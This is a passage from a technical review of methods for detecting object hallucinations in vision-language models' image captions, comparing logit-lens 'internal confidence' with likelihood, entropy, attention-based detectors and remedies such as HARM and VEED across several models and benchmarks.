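Internal confidence is steadier across datasets on the older models. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, entropy drops from 71.4% on COCO to 53.1% on Pascal VOC, while internal confidence drops three points. On InstructBLIP, though, internal confidence drops ten points between COCO and Objects365, and on Qwen3-VL with Objects365 it is no better than likelihood. (For likelihood on InstructBLIP with Objects365, the paper's appendix gives 69.6 instead of 61.6.)

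An even simpler baseline does better than all of these on COCO. Models hallucinate more towards the end of a caption, perhaps because they infer objects from those already mentioned. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* scores each object only by how early its name comes in the caption. This baseline reached an AUROC of 83.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 73.9% on Qwen3-VL, about five points above internal confidence on each. The two methods were level on InstructBLIP and InternVL2. In LLaVA, internal confidence cannot use this pattern because the caption does not affect it. Its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with word position (at most 0.43), so it supplies information that position lacks. Newer detectors also score higher than internal confidence on LLaVA-1.5, and *GLSim* led by 10.8 points in its own test.

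### What an AUPR of 92% means

Lai and colleagues report an AUPR of 91.2% for internal confidence on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 92.0% on Qwen3-VL. Hallucinated objects made up 22.3% of LLaVA-1.5's object mentions and 10.7% of Qwen3-VL's, so random scores would reach about 77.7% and 89.3%. Although the two AUPRs are similar, the gain over chance is 13.5 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 2.7 points on Qwen3-VL.

Dividing the gain by the largest possible gain puts models with different hallucination rates on one scale:

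$$\frac{\text{AUPR} - \text{share of real objects}}{1 - \text{share of real objects}}.$$

The table applies this to the COCO results of the two studies that treat real objects as the positive class. All figures are percentages.

| Study | Model | Hallucinated | AUPR by chance | AUPR, internal confidence | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 22.3 | 77.7 | 91.2 | 61 |
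| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.7 | 89.3 | 92.0 | 25 |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.6 | 78.4 | 90.6 | 57 |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 11.8 | 88.2 | 95.8 | 65 |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | InstructBLIP-7B | 26.0 | 74.0 | 93.6 | 75 |

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* treats hallucinations as the positive class, which makes weak results easier to see. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, internal confidence reached an AUPR of 57.5%, compared with 46.4% for entropy and 25.1% for chance. On Qwen3-VL, the figures were 38.2% for internal confidence, 38.9% for entropy and 20.8% for chance. On Gemma-4-E4B, internal confidence had a lower AUPR than entropy (25.6% versus 29.7%) but a higher AUROC.

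These figures can be translated into false alarms. Suppose that the scores of real and hallucinated objects follow two bell curves of equal width, perhaps after rescaling, and that a user sets the threshold to catch half of the hallucinated objects. Per 100 mentioned objects, the detector would then flag the following:

- InstructBLIP (AUROC 84.6%): 13 hallucinated objects and about 6 real ones.
- LLaVA-1.5-7B (AUROC 73.5%): 11 hallucinated objects and about 15 real ones.
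- Qwen3-VL (AUROC 67.7%): 5 hallucinated objects and about 23 real ones.

On Qwen3-VL, more than four out of five warnings would be wrong. Warnings are less reliable here partly because the AUROC is lower and partly because the model hallucinates less often, which leaves fewer errors among more real objects.

### Why newer models score lower

One possible cause is the way newer models take in the image. Qwen3-VL uses DeepStack, which feeds image features into several layers of the language model instead of only at the input. Lai and colleagues found that their detector was more sensitive to the choice of layer on Qwen3-VL, and they suggest that DeepStack disrupts the gradual build-up of meaning from layer to layer. Internal confidence relies on the same build-up. However, internal confidence also reaches only 66.6% on InternVL3, which has an ordinary mapping network between the vision encoder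 and the language model.

Token compression is another possible explanation. The recent Qwen and InternVL models merge each block of four neighbouring patches into one image token, so two small objects can end up in the same hidden state and compete for probability in the same softmax. But InstructBLIP compresses the image far more and has the highest AUROC. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the Q-Former, whose long training on matching images with text may have taught it to filter out visual errors before they reach the language model. If so, the training of the compressing module matters more than the number of tokens.

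Hallucinations may be harder to detect in models that hallucinate less. LLaVA-RLAIF-V is a version of LLaVA trained further on feedback from AI models, and only 6.7% of its object mentions are hallucinated. Lai and colleagues measured an AUROC of 67.8% for internal confidence on this model, against 73.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has the same basic design. They reason that the extra training removed the hallucinations that were easy to detect. However, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1 also hallucinate little, and internal confidence reached an AUROC of 78% on LLaVA-NeXT and 83% on Cambrian-1.

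The logit lens may work less well on some language models. Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3-8B all contain language models from the Qwen family, and Neo and colleagues had found that the lens named the correct object at far fewer patches in a small Qwen2-VL model than in LLaVA. InternVL2-8B, which has a different language model, scored 77.1%, but Shikra and Gemma-4, which are not built on Qwen either, reached only 68.5% and 69.8%. A large multilingual vocabulary could also contribute, because it can split the probability among more versions of each word. When Lai and colleagues decoded the word "image" in the prompt of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, the top entries included several spellings of "image" and its Chinese equivalents. No study has varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so the cause is unknown.

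Internal confidence can't be computed for models that keep image tokens out of the language model's input sequence. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares how five models take in images, and four of them place image tokens in that sequence. The fifth, Llama-3.2-Vision, instead uses cross-attention in 8 of its 40 layers, where text positions look up information in the vision encoder's output. Its language model therefore produces no hidden states $h_l(k_i)$ for the image, which the formula uses as inputs. One could multiply the encoder's vectors by $W_U$ directly, but they have not passed through the layers that make image tokens readable. Likelihood and entropy still work on such a model.

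### Near-chance results on yes/no and attribute questions

Lai and colleagues also tested internal confidence on POPE's yes/no questions. Its AUROC was 54.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 52.0% on InstructBLIP, 63.7% on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and 46.4% on Qwen3-VL. Likelihood did better on all four models, with 64.3% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 68.4% on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Entropy reached 73.5% on Qwen3-VL.

These numbers are probably weak evidence about objects, because the detector seems to have searched the image for the wrong word. The paper defines the scored word as part of the model's response, and the response to a POPE question is "yes" or "no". Lai and colleagues also describe POPE as a test beyond object words. For a "yes" answer, internal confidence would then be the highest probability of "yes" at any image token, but "yes" doesn't name anything visible in a photograph.

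The paper's appendix labels responses containing "Yes" as real and all others as hallucinated, but the AUPR values do not fit that labeling. POPE has equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects, so an accurate model should answer "yes" about half the time. On a balanced set, a score with an AUROC of 54% could not have an AUPR above about 74%, but the value for LLaVA-1.5-7B is 85.9%. Positives must have made up much more than half of the responses, and a share of about 85% would fit the model's correct answers. If correct answers were the positives, the test measured how well a score for the answer word predicts whether the model was right. Lai and colleagues do not report the obvious alternative, which is to use the score for the object named in the question. That test would resemble the comparison of present and absent COCO categories, where internal confidence did separate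 the groups.

CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions about the colour, number and position of simple solids, raises a similar problem. Internal confidence had an AUROC of 41.7% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 56.1% on Qwen3-VL, while entropy reached 51.9% and 72.7%. A count such as "3" doesn't appear in any single image patch, although a colour does. But if a scene contains a red cube and a blue ball, "red" can be read from the image tokens whichever object the question is about. On LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, internal confidence had an AUROC of 51.8%. Its AUPR was 99.4%, but only because the model answered almost every question correctly.

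### How reliable the labels are

All the caption results depend on automatic labels. CHAIR and its variants match strings while ignoring context, so a caption that describes an "orange" shirt can be counted as mentioning the fruit. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* excludes the objects that the matching repeatedly got wrong, and reports in its appendix that the main results hold despite the remaining label noise.

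Missing annotations have a less obvious effect. If annotators overlooked a real object, its mention gets a hallucinated label. Suppose that this happens to 2 of every 100 mentioned objects, and that these objects score like other real ones. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, where 22.3 of every 100 mentions have a hallucinated label, 9% of those labels would be wrong. For Qwen3-VL, with 10.7, the share would be 19%, and for LLaVA-RLAIF-V, with 6.7, it would be 30%. A wrongly labelled real object beats another real object only half the time, so with a share $e$ of wrong labels the measured AUROC becomes

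$$(1-e)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + e \cdot 0.5.$$

A detector with a true AUROC of 80% would score 77% on LLaVA-1.5, 74% on Qwen3-VL and 71% on LLaVA-RLAIF-V. The same number of annotation gaps would therefore lower any detector's measured AUROC more on a model that hallucinates less, which could explain some of the drop on newer models. The 2% is an assumption, and annotation gaps could also raise the measured AUROC. Annotators probably overlook small or half-hidden objects most often, and if those objects also have low internal confidence, the detector would flag them as hallucinated, matching the wrong labels.

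Reported hallucination rates show how large the labelling problem is. For Qwen3-VL on COCO, Lai and colleagues found that 10.7% of object mentions were hallucinated, while *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* reports 20.8%. The latter counts only the first mention of each object, which may explain part of the gap, since captions tend to mention the main subject repeatedly. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the rates are much closer, at 22.3% and 25.1%.

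CHAIR uses synonym lists, so it labels "player" as real if the image contains a person. Internal confidence is the probability of the word "player" itself, so an object labeled real can still get a low score.

The category lists also limit what the tests cover. Outside COCO, Jiang and colleagues show only examples of edited captions for images from a 24-image collection. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues point out that tests with COCO and Pascal VOC categories miss objects outside those lists and errors in attributes, relations, counts and actions. Objects365 has the longest category list of the three, and internal confidence scored lower on it than on COCO for all five models that Lai and colleagues tested.

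## Real objects that score low because they are small, occluded or named differently

Internal confidence wrongly flags a captioned object as hallucinated when the object is in the picture but its word scores below the threshold at every image token and every layer. This happens either because the object is small or partly hidden, so the image tokens contain too little information about it, or because the tokens represent it with a different word.

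### How many image tokens a small object gets

COCO's evaluation rules call an object small if it covers less than 32 × 32 pixels. Many COCO photographs are 640 pixels wide, and LLaVA-1.5 scales images to 336 pixels wide, which shrinks a 32-pixel-wide object to about 17 pixels. Each patch is 14 pixels wide, so a 32 × 32 object covers an area of about 1.4 patches, the equivalent of one or two of the 576 image tokens. This assumes that the software pads the photograph to a square. If it squeezes a 640 × 480 photograph into a square instead, the object's area is about 1.9 patches.

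Objects rarely line up with the grid. A 17-pixel square always overlaps at least four patches. Depending on its position, it can fill one patch completely or, when centered on a corner where four patches meet, only 36% of each. Averaged over random positions, it fills about 71% of the patch it covers most.

| Width of a square object in the photograph | Width after scaling | Area in patches | Patches it fills completely |
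|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 8.4 pixels | 0.36 | 0 |
| 32 pixels | 16.8 pixels | 1.44 | 0 or 1 |
| 64 pixels | 33.6 pixels | 5.76 | 1 to 4 |
| 96 pixels | 50.4 pixels | 12.96 | 4 to 9 |

COCO's "large" objects start at 96 × 96 pixels, so even the smallest of them covers only about 2% of the image tokens.

Small objects can score low because they cover few patches, and only a minority of an object's patches decode to its name (23.7% in Neo and colleagues' test on fairly large objects). If each patch had an independent 23.7% chance of decoding correctly, at least one would do so 24% of the time for a one-patch object, 42% for two patches, 74% for five and 93% for ten. In practice, extra patches help less than this because neighbouring patches look alike. The 23.7% is probably too high for a patch that the object only half fills.

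The vision encoder can help small objects score higher because its patches exchange information. Neo and colleagues' overwriting experiment showed that neighbouring tokens hold some of the evidence for an object. The maximum is taken over those tokens too. However, the experiment did not cover objects too small for LLaVA to recognise.

### Sharing a patch with something else

If a spoon fills half a patch, the other half shows the table. An invented example illustrates how steeply the reading can fall. Suppose that a patch showing only the spoon gives "spoon" a logit of 14, a patch showing only the table gives "table" a logit of 14, and every other word has a logit of 0. Suppose also that in a mixed patch each logit shrinks in proportion to the object's share $s$ of the area. With 32,000 vocabulary entries, the probability of "spoon" is

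$$p(s) = \frac{e^{14s}}{e^{14s} + e^{14(1-s)} + 31{,}998}.$$

| Share of the patch that the spoon fills | Probability of "spoon" |
|---|---|
| 100% | 97% |
| 71% | 39% |
| 60% | 12% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 36% | 0.4% |

A spoon that fills half the patch has half the logit of one that fills the whole patch, but only a thirtieth of the probability. With LLaVA's threshold of 0.1, the detector would flag the spoon as hallucinated whenever it filled less than about 58% of its best patch. Real image tokens need not mix in proportion to area, and the language model's layers may strengthen one of the two readings. But the softmax will still turn a moderate drop in logit into a large drop in probability.

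Occlusion has the same effect on larger objects. Suppose a chair is 64 × 64 pixels, and a person standing in front of it leaves only a 16 × 64 strip visible. The strip has the same area as a 32 × 32 square, but after scaling it is 8.4 pixels wide and can fill at most 60% of any patch. With the numbers from the spoon example, this gives a reading of 12%, just above the threshold. If a grid line runs down the middle of the strip, the chair fills 30% of the patches on each side and the reading drops to about 0.1%. The word "person" also competes with "chair" in these patches.

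Recognition also depends on which part of the object is visible. A dog can be easy to recognise from its head alone, while a strip of chair leg may give the encoder little information about the chair.

Merging patches into fewer tokens, as recent Qwen and InternVL models do, does not by itself explain why internal confidence does worse on these models than on LLaVA. Merging 14-pixel patches in 2 × 2 blocks makes each token cover 28 × 28 pixels of the input, so at LLaVA's input size a 17-pixel object would fill at most 36% of a token. But models that merge patches can also take in larger images, which almost cancels out the effect. For a 640-pixel photograph, each LLaVA-1.5 token covers a square of the original about 27 pixels wide, compared with 28 pixels in a model that reads the photograph at full size and merges patches.

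This comparison does not apply to InstructBLIP, whose query tokens have no fixed place in the picture.

### Higher input resolution

Doubling the input width to 672 pixels makes a 32-pixel object cover 5.8 patches instead of 1.4, so it completely fills at least one. This should remove much of the problem for objects of that size. Enlarging a photograph beyond its original resolution adds patches but no detail.

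LLaVA-NeXT works roughly this way. It cuts a larger version of the picture into tiles, encodes each separately and adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture. Internal confidence did better on LLaVA-NeXT than on LLaVA-1.5 in Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' test, but the two models differ in training data as well as resolution, and the test covers objects of all sizes.

Higher resolution also has a drawback for this score. LLaVA-NeXT can use up to 2,880 image tokens, five times as many as LLaVA-1.5, so a word for an absent object has more chances to score high by accident. Its threshold is also four times as high, so a small object needs a higher probability to count as real. Testing whether resolution helps would require running one model on the same photographs at two input sizes and reporting results for small objects separately.

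### Indirect evidence on size and occlusion

The studies that test internal confidence do not break down their main results by object size or occlusion, and a limited literature search found no other test that does. The geometric argument above is therefore a prediction about false alarms, and the available evidence bears on it only indirectly.

The closest experiment is in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. It was motivated by a suspicion that models mention large, obvious objects first and small ones later, and that small objects are more prone to hallucination. To break this order, the experiment prompted LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the least obvious, smallest or hardest-to-see elements first. Hallucinations then appeared earlier in the captions. On objects that appeared in captions from both the original prompt and this one, two detectors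 that rely on attention weights fell to near chance, below internal confidence.

We can learn little from this result about how internal confidence handles small objects. In LLaVA, a word's internal confidence does not depend on the prompt, so it was the same in both cases. Internal confidence overtook the attention-based scores because they got worse.

The detector in *Beyond the Global Scores* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty with small objects. One of its two scores compares the hidden state of an object's word with every image patch and averages the similarities of the top 5%. In LLaVA-1.5 that is about 29 patches, twenty times the area of a 32-pixel object, so the average for such an object would consist mostly of background. Yet narrowing the average to the top 1%, about six patches, lowered the AUROC from 83.9% to 81.4%. Those figures cover objects of all sizes,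 so the wider average could still be worse for small ones.

Their other score measures how concentrated the model's attention is. It discards small clusters of high attention, because models often attend strongly to irrelevant spots. It could therefore also discard the attention on a real object one or two patches wide. Nguyen and colleagues argue that their formula preserves small background objects, but they report no results by object size.

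In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues used COCO's outlines to find which class each image patch belongs to, then checked whether the logit lens ranked that class among its top three. It did for 32.7% of 55,988 patches. Several classes of small objects scored much higher, including toothbrushes (78.9%), cell phones (73.4%) and apples (70.2%). Others scored much lower, including remote controls (14.3%) and cups (9.4%). Couches, which are large, scored 33.4%. Some of the small classes have very few patches (19 for toothbrushes), but there is no sign that patches on small kinds of objects are harder to read in general. Size would then matter mainly because a small object has fewer patches to read.

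The same word can also score very differently in two pictures. In one of the published InstructBLIP examples, a man holds a fork over a plate of cake, and "fork" scores 97.46%. In another, the caption puts a fork near a kitchen sink, and "fork" scores 0.07%. The name cannot explain this difference. The second fork may be tiny or may not exist, and the low score doesn't show which.

### Broad names: "person" and "skier"

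The class "person" has by far the most patches, 11,528, which is a fifth of the whole test. It was in the top three for only 0.5% of them, almost the worst result of any class. Without these patches, the overall figure would rise from 32.7% to about 41%.

| COCO class | In the top 3 | In the top 10 | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 0.5% | 12.6% | 11,528 |
| sports ball | 4.4% | 20.0% | 45 |
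| cup | 9.4% | 30.4% | 181 |
| dining table | 25.4% | 74.9% | 7,403 |
| banana | 77.2% | 83.2% | 101 |
| stop sign | 85.7% | 89.9% | 237 |
| toilet | 92.0% | 99.6% | 1,131 |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the image tokens represent people with more specific words, such as "doctor", "skier" or "girl", which leaves little probability for "person". "Banana" has no such competitors, because COCO uses the everyday word. "Sports ball" probably does, since hardly anyone calls a football that. The rise for "dining table" from 25.4% to 74.9% suggests that the word is often present but ranks behind others, perhaps those for the plates and food on the table.

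It is unclear whether the ranking covered the whole vocabulary or only the 80 class names. If it covered only the class names, random guessing would put the right class in the top ten 12.5% of the time, about the same as the 12.6% for "person".

The explanation is still a hypothesis, but the published caption examples fit it. "Man" scores 96.33% in one picture and 25.49% in another, while "woman" scores 83.76% and "girl" 29.65%. "Person" appears in the score lists for four captions but never scores above 2.10%. The comparison is not clean, because three of those captions place people in a wider scene, where they may be small or hallucinated. The fourth mentions people only in the phrase "a cozy seating area for two people", which describes a table, not anyone sitting there.

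Internal confidence avoids part of this problem because it scores the word in the caption, not the name of the COCO class. If the model writes "a skier", the detector scores "skier". Problems arise when the caption uses the broader word, as in "several people are visible in the background". In three of the four examples, the caption uses "people" but the published score is for "person". Converting plurals to singulars helps match captions to COCO's labels, but it can make the detector score the wrong word. The vocabulary can hold separate entries for the two forms, and a patch showing a crowd may well decode to "people".

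A real object can be flagged as hallucinated because the model uses a different word for it, even when the model recognizes it well. A skier could fill half the picture, and each of 200 patches could decode to "skier" with 90% probability, leaving at most 10% for "person" in each of those readings.

### Names of several word pieces

Names with several pieces cause false alarms less often than one might expect. The per-class results cover 14 of COCO's 15 two-word class names. One of them, "dining table", accounts for more than three quarters of their patches. The other 13 together reach about 50% in the top three, compared with about 44% for the one-word classes other than "person". The comparison is approximate because a single word such as "toothbrush" can also consist of several pieces.

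When an object's name is split into pieces, its score depends on how the detector combines their probabilities. At an image token, the logit lens gives the probability of each piece as the next token. The first piece of a name can follow almost anything, but a later piece usually makes sense only after the first. If "giraffe" splits into "gir" and "affe", a patch on the animal's neck may give "gir" a high probability, but "affe" would probably stay low. Averaging the two would roughly halve the score of a real giraffe. Taking the maximum, as Jiang and colleagues do for detection, keeps the probability of "gir".

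Using only the first piece, as the later studies do, also works for the giraffe, but it works less well when the first piece is a word with its own meaning. The first piece of "fire hydrant" is probably "fire", and the first piece of "wine glass" is probably "wine". A patch on a hydrant that decodes to the start of "hydrant" contributes nothing to a score based on "fire". Taking the maximum over pieces would count that patch, but it would also count any fire in the picture as evidence of a hydrant.

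### Synonyms and rare names

A clear published example of a naming error comes from InstructBLIP. For an image of an airliner on a runway, the model's internal confidence is 56.59% for "airplane", which passes the 20% threshold, but 19.46% for "plane", which falls just below it.

If both values come from the same image token and layer, the competition between the two words is enough to explain the false alarm. Without "airplane" in the vocabulary, its probability would go to the other words in proportion, and "plane" would reach

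$$\frac{0.1946}{1 - 0.5659} \approx 0.45,$$

more than twice the threshold. The logits of the two words would differ by only about 1.07. (The calculation treats "airplane" as one vocabulary entry. If it consists of several pieces, its score could come from any of them.)

Adding up the probabilities of synonyms at each image token before taking the maximum would remove this error:

$$c_S = \max_{l,\,i} \sum_{w \in S} \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, h_l(k_i)\big)_w ,$$

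where $S$ is the set of names for the object. If the two readings coincide, the aircraft would score 76%. The sum needs no extra computation to speak of, because the softmax already covers the whole vocabulary. It also raises the scores of absent objects, so the threshold would have to change.

CHAIR's synonym lists cover the 80 COCO classes. For other objects, a language model could write the synonyms. Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, though their aim was to help vision-language models recognise rare objects. Their synonyms for "stroller" included "baby carriage" and "pushchair".

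The set for a broad name should include more specific names. For example, the set for "person" should include "skier", because a high reading for "skier" is good evidence that the picture shows a person. "Person" should be left out of the set for "skier", since a high reading for it is only weak evidence of a skier. CHAIR's lists do not make this distinction, because they map specific words such as "skier" to the same class as "person".

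Another option is to leave the competing words out. *Revisit What You See* (2025) reports that image tokens reveal rich meaning when they are projected onto only a coherent subset of the vocabulary. Suppose a patch gives "skier" 60%, "snow" 20%, "skis" 5% and "person" 2%, with the rest spread over other words. If the projection covers only the 80 COCO names, and those other than "skis" and "person" get almost nothing, "person" rises to 2/7, or 29%. However, all the probability for a patch of empty snow is then also divided among COCO names, which raises the score of some absent object. The method also needs a list of candidate objects in advance, and a caption can mention objects that aren't on it.

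Neither change helps if the image tokens carry the wrong name. Hu and colleagues show a street scene with a clearly visible bollard that LLaVA-1.5-7B identified as a traffic light. The model's attention maps show relatively little attention on the bollard. They attribute such errors to the scarcity of rare objects in the training data. Even if a caption named the bollard correctly, the detector might flag it, because the image tokens could lean towards the more common object. But Hu and colleagues examined attention and answers, not logit-lens readings, so we don't know whether the bollard's own patches decode to "traffic light" or to something closer to the right word.

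## Hallucinated objects that score high

Internal confidence misses a hallucination when the word for an absent object scores above the threshold at some image token. In Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the hallucinated object scored higher in about a quarter of random pairs of one hallucinated and one real object.

The word for an absent object could appear in the image tokens for at least three reasons. A patch may show something that looks like the object, such as a dark rectangle that resembles a phone. The scene may suggest an object usually found there, as a kitchen suggests a microwave. The vision encoder may also encode part of the picture incorrectly before the language model receives it. These causes overlap, since the encoder can easily encode a patch that resembles a phone incorrectly.

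### Attention to real and hallucinated objects

A common explanation of object hallucination is that the model gives the image too little attention. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, tested this by having LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images. For each generated token, they recorded how the model divided its attention between the image tokens and the text. Words that do not name objects drew little on the image after the first layer or two. Object words followed a pattern with four stages:

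- In layers 1–2, attention is high on both image and text.
- In layers 3–19, text dominates.
- In layers 20–27, the image dominates. Wang and colleagues call this the image-attention stage.
- In layers 28–32, attention returns to the text.

In layers 20–27, the model used the image about equally for real and hallucinated objects, and in both cases its attention focused on specific regions. The same was true of LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra and Qwen2-VL-7B, although this stage covers different layers in each.

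This seems to conflict with the success of SVAR, a detector that sums an object word's attention to the image. It reached an AUROC of 74.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B in Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' test. But SVAR reads layers 5–18, before the image-attention stage, and much of its success may come from word position. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, deleting the sentences before an object's name on LLaVA-1.5-13B changed SVAR's score but left internal confidence unchanged. The paper attributes about 93% of the change in SVAR's score to the name's earlier position in the caption.

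Wang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the image tokens with the most attention. For a real suitcase, these tokens decoded to "suit" and "lug", pieces of "suitcase" and "luggage". For a hallucinated cell phone, the attention fell on a blurry spot on the ground, which did not decode to a phone.

### A consistency check on the attended patches

They turned this observation into a detector. For LLaVA-1.5-7B it works as follows.

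1. Average each generated token's total attention to the image over layers 20–27. Keep the token if the result is above 0.15 and a part-of-speech tagger labels it a noun. The tagger removes words such as "red" and "two", which can also draw fairly strongly on the image.
2. Find the three image tokens that receive the most attention from the object word in those layers.
3. Apply the logit lens to their hidden states and take the most probable vocabulary entry for each.
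4. Compare these entries with a set of words similar in meaning to the object's name. The set comes from WordNet, a database of relations between English words, with a similarity threshold of 0.8.
5. Label the object real if at least one entry matches the set, and hallucinated otherwise.

Unlike internal confidence, the check reads only the patches that the model used for the word, requires a matching word to rank first, and accepts synonyms. Accepting synonyms should prevent naming errors like the one with "plane" and "airplane".

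Wang and colleagues compared the detectors on captions of 500 COCO images, with hallucinated objects as the positive class. The table's uncertainty score, from *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), gives the same ranking as likelihood.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty score | 59.7% | 64.2% | 61.8% |
| Internal confidence | 67.2% | 69.1% | 68.1% |
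| SVAR | 65.0% | 72.2% | 68.4% |
| Consistency check | 78.7% | 79.6% | 79.3% |

(The precision and recall of the consistency check give an F1 of 79.1%, not 79.3%.)

The precision figures are probably too high for ordinary captions because the test set was probably balanced between real and hallucinated objects. Assuming normally distributed scores with equal variance, internal confidence would reach this precision and recall on a balanced set with an AUROC of about 74%, a value that agrees with other tests. It would need about 90% if 22.3% of the mentions were hallucinated, as Lai and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5-7B. At that share, the same error rates would give a precision of about 51% for the consistency check and 37% for internal confidence.

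The supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths* varies the number of attended patches that the detector reads. The last column below is 100% minus the recall.

| Patches read | Precision | Recall | Hallucinated objects accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 70.3% | 80.0% | 20.1% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 79.6% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 80.3% | 72.3% | 27.7% |
| 5 | 81.2% | 66.9% | 33.1% |

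Up to a third of hallucinated objects therefore have a matching word ranked first at one of their five most attended patches, which make up less than 1% of the image tokens. The share may be lower because the attention filter in the first step may let some hallucinated objects through without checking their patches for a matching word. Internal confidence uses every image token, which gives an absent object more chances to pass.

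The three-patch row matches the main result exactly, which suggests that Wang and colleagues chose the number of patches on the test data. That favours their detector somewhat, but its F1 is still 74.8% with two patches and 76.1% with four, well above the 68.1% for internal confidence.

The check works less well on other models, with an F1 of 76.3% on LLaVA-1.5-13B, 71.9% on Shikra and 70.0% on Qwen2-VL-7B. In Qwen2-VL, the logit lens gave meaningful words only in the last one or two layers. This supports the idea that internal confidence is less accurate on Qwen models because the lens matches their hidden states poorly.

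### Look-alike patches and contextual priors

To find out why the model attends to a region that doesn't contain the object it names, Wang and colleagues covered the most attended image patches and generated the caption again. If the hallucinated word disappeared, they attributed the error to visual uncertainty, meaning an ambiguous region had caused it. If the word remained, they attributed the error to a contextual prior, meaning the model had produced the word from learned associations between objects. Among the hallucinations in 500 LLaVA-1.5-7B captions, visual uncertainty was about twice as common as a contextual prior.

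| Hallucinated object | Where the attention fell | Decoded word | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| handbag | folds of clothing or small shadows | "bottle" | visual uncertainty |
| bicycle | distant grass or blurry texture | "truck" or "motor" | visual uncertainty |
| microwave | part of a kitchen | "vent" | contextual prior |
| chair | part of a bedroom | "lamp" | contextual prior |

Look-alike regions are probably the harder cases for internal confidence. Suppose the lens gives "motor" 70% and "bicycle" 15% at the blurry patch. The consistency check would reject "bicycle" because another word ranks first, but internal confidence would accept it because 15% is above LLaVA's threshold of 10%. In the microwave example, the lens correctly identifies the object at the attended patch, so there is no obvious reason for "microwave" to score high there, though it could still score high elsewhere in the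 picture.

*On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) also links errors to look-alikes. It examined four captioning models and found that highly uncertain words often occurred with unusual textures, blurred images or features resembling the predicted object.

The masking test does not separate the two types cleanly, because the model rewrites the whole caption and may drop an object for other reasons. In the bicycle example, the new caption also left out a parked car that the first one had mentioned. Covering randomly chosen patches would show how often an object disappears from the caption by chance.

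*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* divides hallucinations by whether they depend on the image. It keeps the caption but replaces the photograph with a plain grey image, then checks whether the model still predicts the hallucinated word at the same place. If it does, the hallucination counts as language-based, and otherwise as image-sensitive. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five white-box detectors, including internal confidence, beat likelihood and entropy by 12 to 24 points of AUPR on language-based hallucinations. On image-sensitive ones, likelihood and entropy about matched the best white-box detectors and beat some others by up to 11 points.

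This fits the expectation that internal confidence is best at catching errors that come from word habits. The image-sensitive group still mixes errors with different causes, since it can include both a microwave suggested by a kitchen scene and a phone suggested by a dark rectangle.

### Remedies for the two types

Wang and colleagues use a separate remedy for each type. For visual uncertainty, High-Attention Regions Masking (HARM) covers the attended patches with black or the image's average colour, and they keep the new caption. HARM changes the image itself, whereas some other methods zero out image tokens inside the model.

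For a contextual prior, they use Visual Evidence Enhanced Decoding (VEED), which replaces or adjusts the model's prediction with the logit-lens reading of the most attended patch:

$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big((1-\alpha)\, W_U h_{\max} + \alpha\, z_{\text{mask}}\big).$$

Here $h_{\max}$ is the hidden state of the most attended image token, and $z_{\text{mask}}$ contains the model's ordinary logits for the next word when the attended patches are covered. A smaller $\alpha$ gives more weight to the patch. The best setting was $\alpha = 0$, which left a hallucinated object in 26.8% of captions, compared with 33.1% at $\alpha = 0.3$. At $\alpha = 0$, the method replaces the model's own prediction with the patch's word.

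One example caption shows the benefit by replacing a hallucinated microwave with a ventilation system. Another shows the risk by replacing two benches with "two Hinweis signs", using the German word for "notice". The switch to German is probably a side effect of VEED, because a patch's most probable word may not match the caption's language or grammar.

The table compares the two remedies together with ordinary greedy decoding on 500 COCO images.

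| Model | CHAIR_S, greedy | CHAIR_S, with remedies | CHAIR_I, greedy | CHAIR_I, with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.8% | 26.8% | 20.4% | 10.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.8% | 31.3% | 19.8% | 12.4% |
| Shikra-7B | 58.4% | 31.4% | 22.2% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.4% | 24.0% | 12.7% | 8.3% |

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, HARM alone lowered CHAIR_S to 34.2% and VEED alone lowered it to 40.8%, so each adds something to the other. The model does not seem to have lowered these rates by mentioning fewer objects. On AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with detailed annotations, the share of hallucinated objects fell from 6.9% to 2.8%, while the model still mentioned about 51% of the annotated objects.

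On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the closest competitor to Wang and colleagues' remedies was PAI, with a CHAIR_S of 29.8%. PAI strengthens attention to the image and contrasts the output with a prediction made without the image. Its result suggests that more attention can help even if hallucinated objects do not start with less of it. On Qwen2-VL, the remedies beat PAI by only 0.7 points.

### Source confounding

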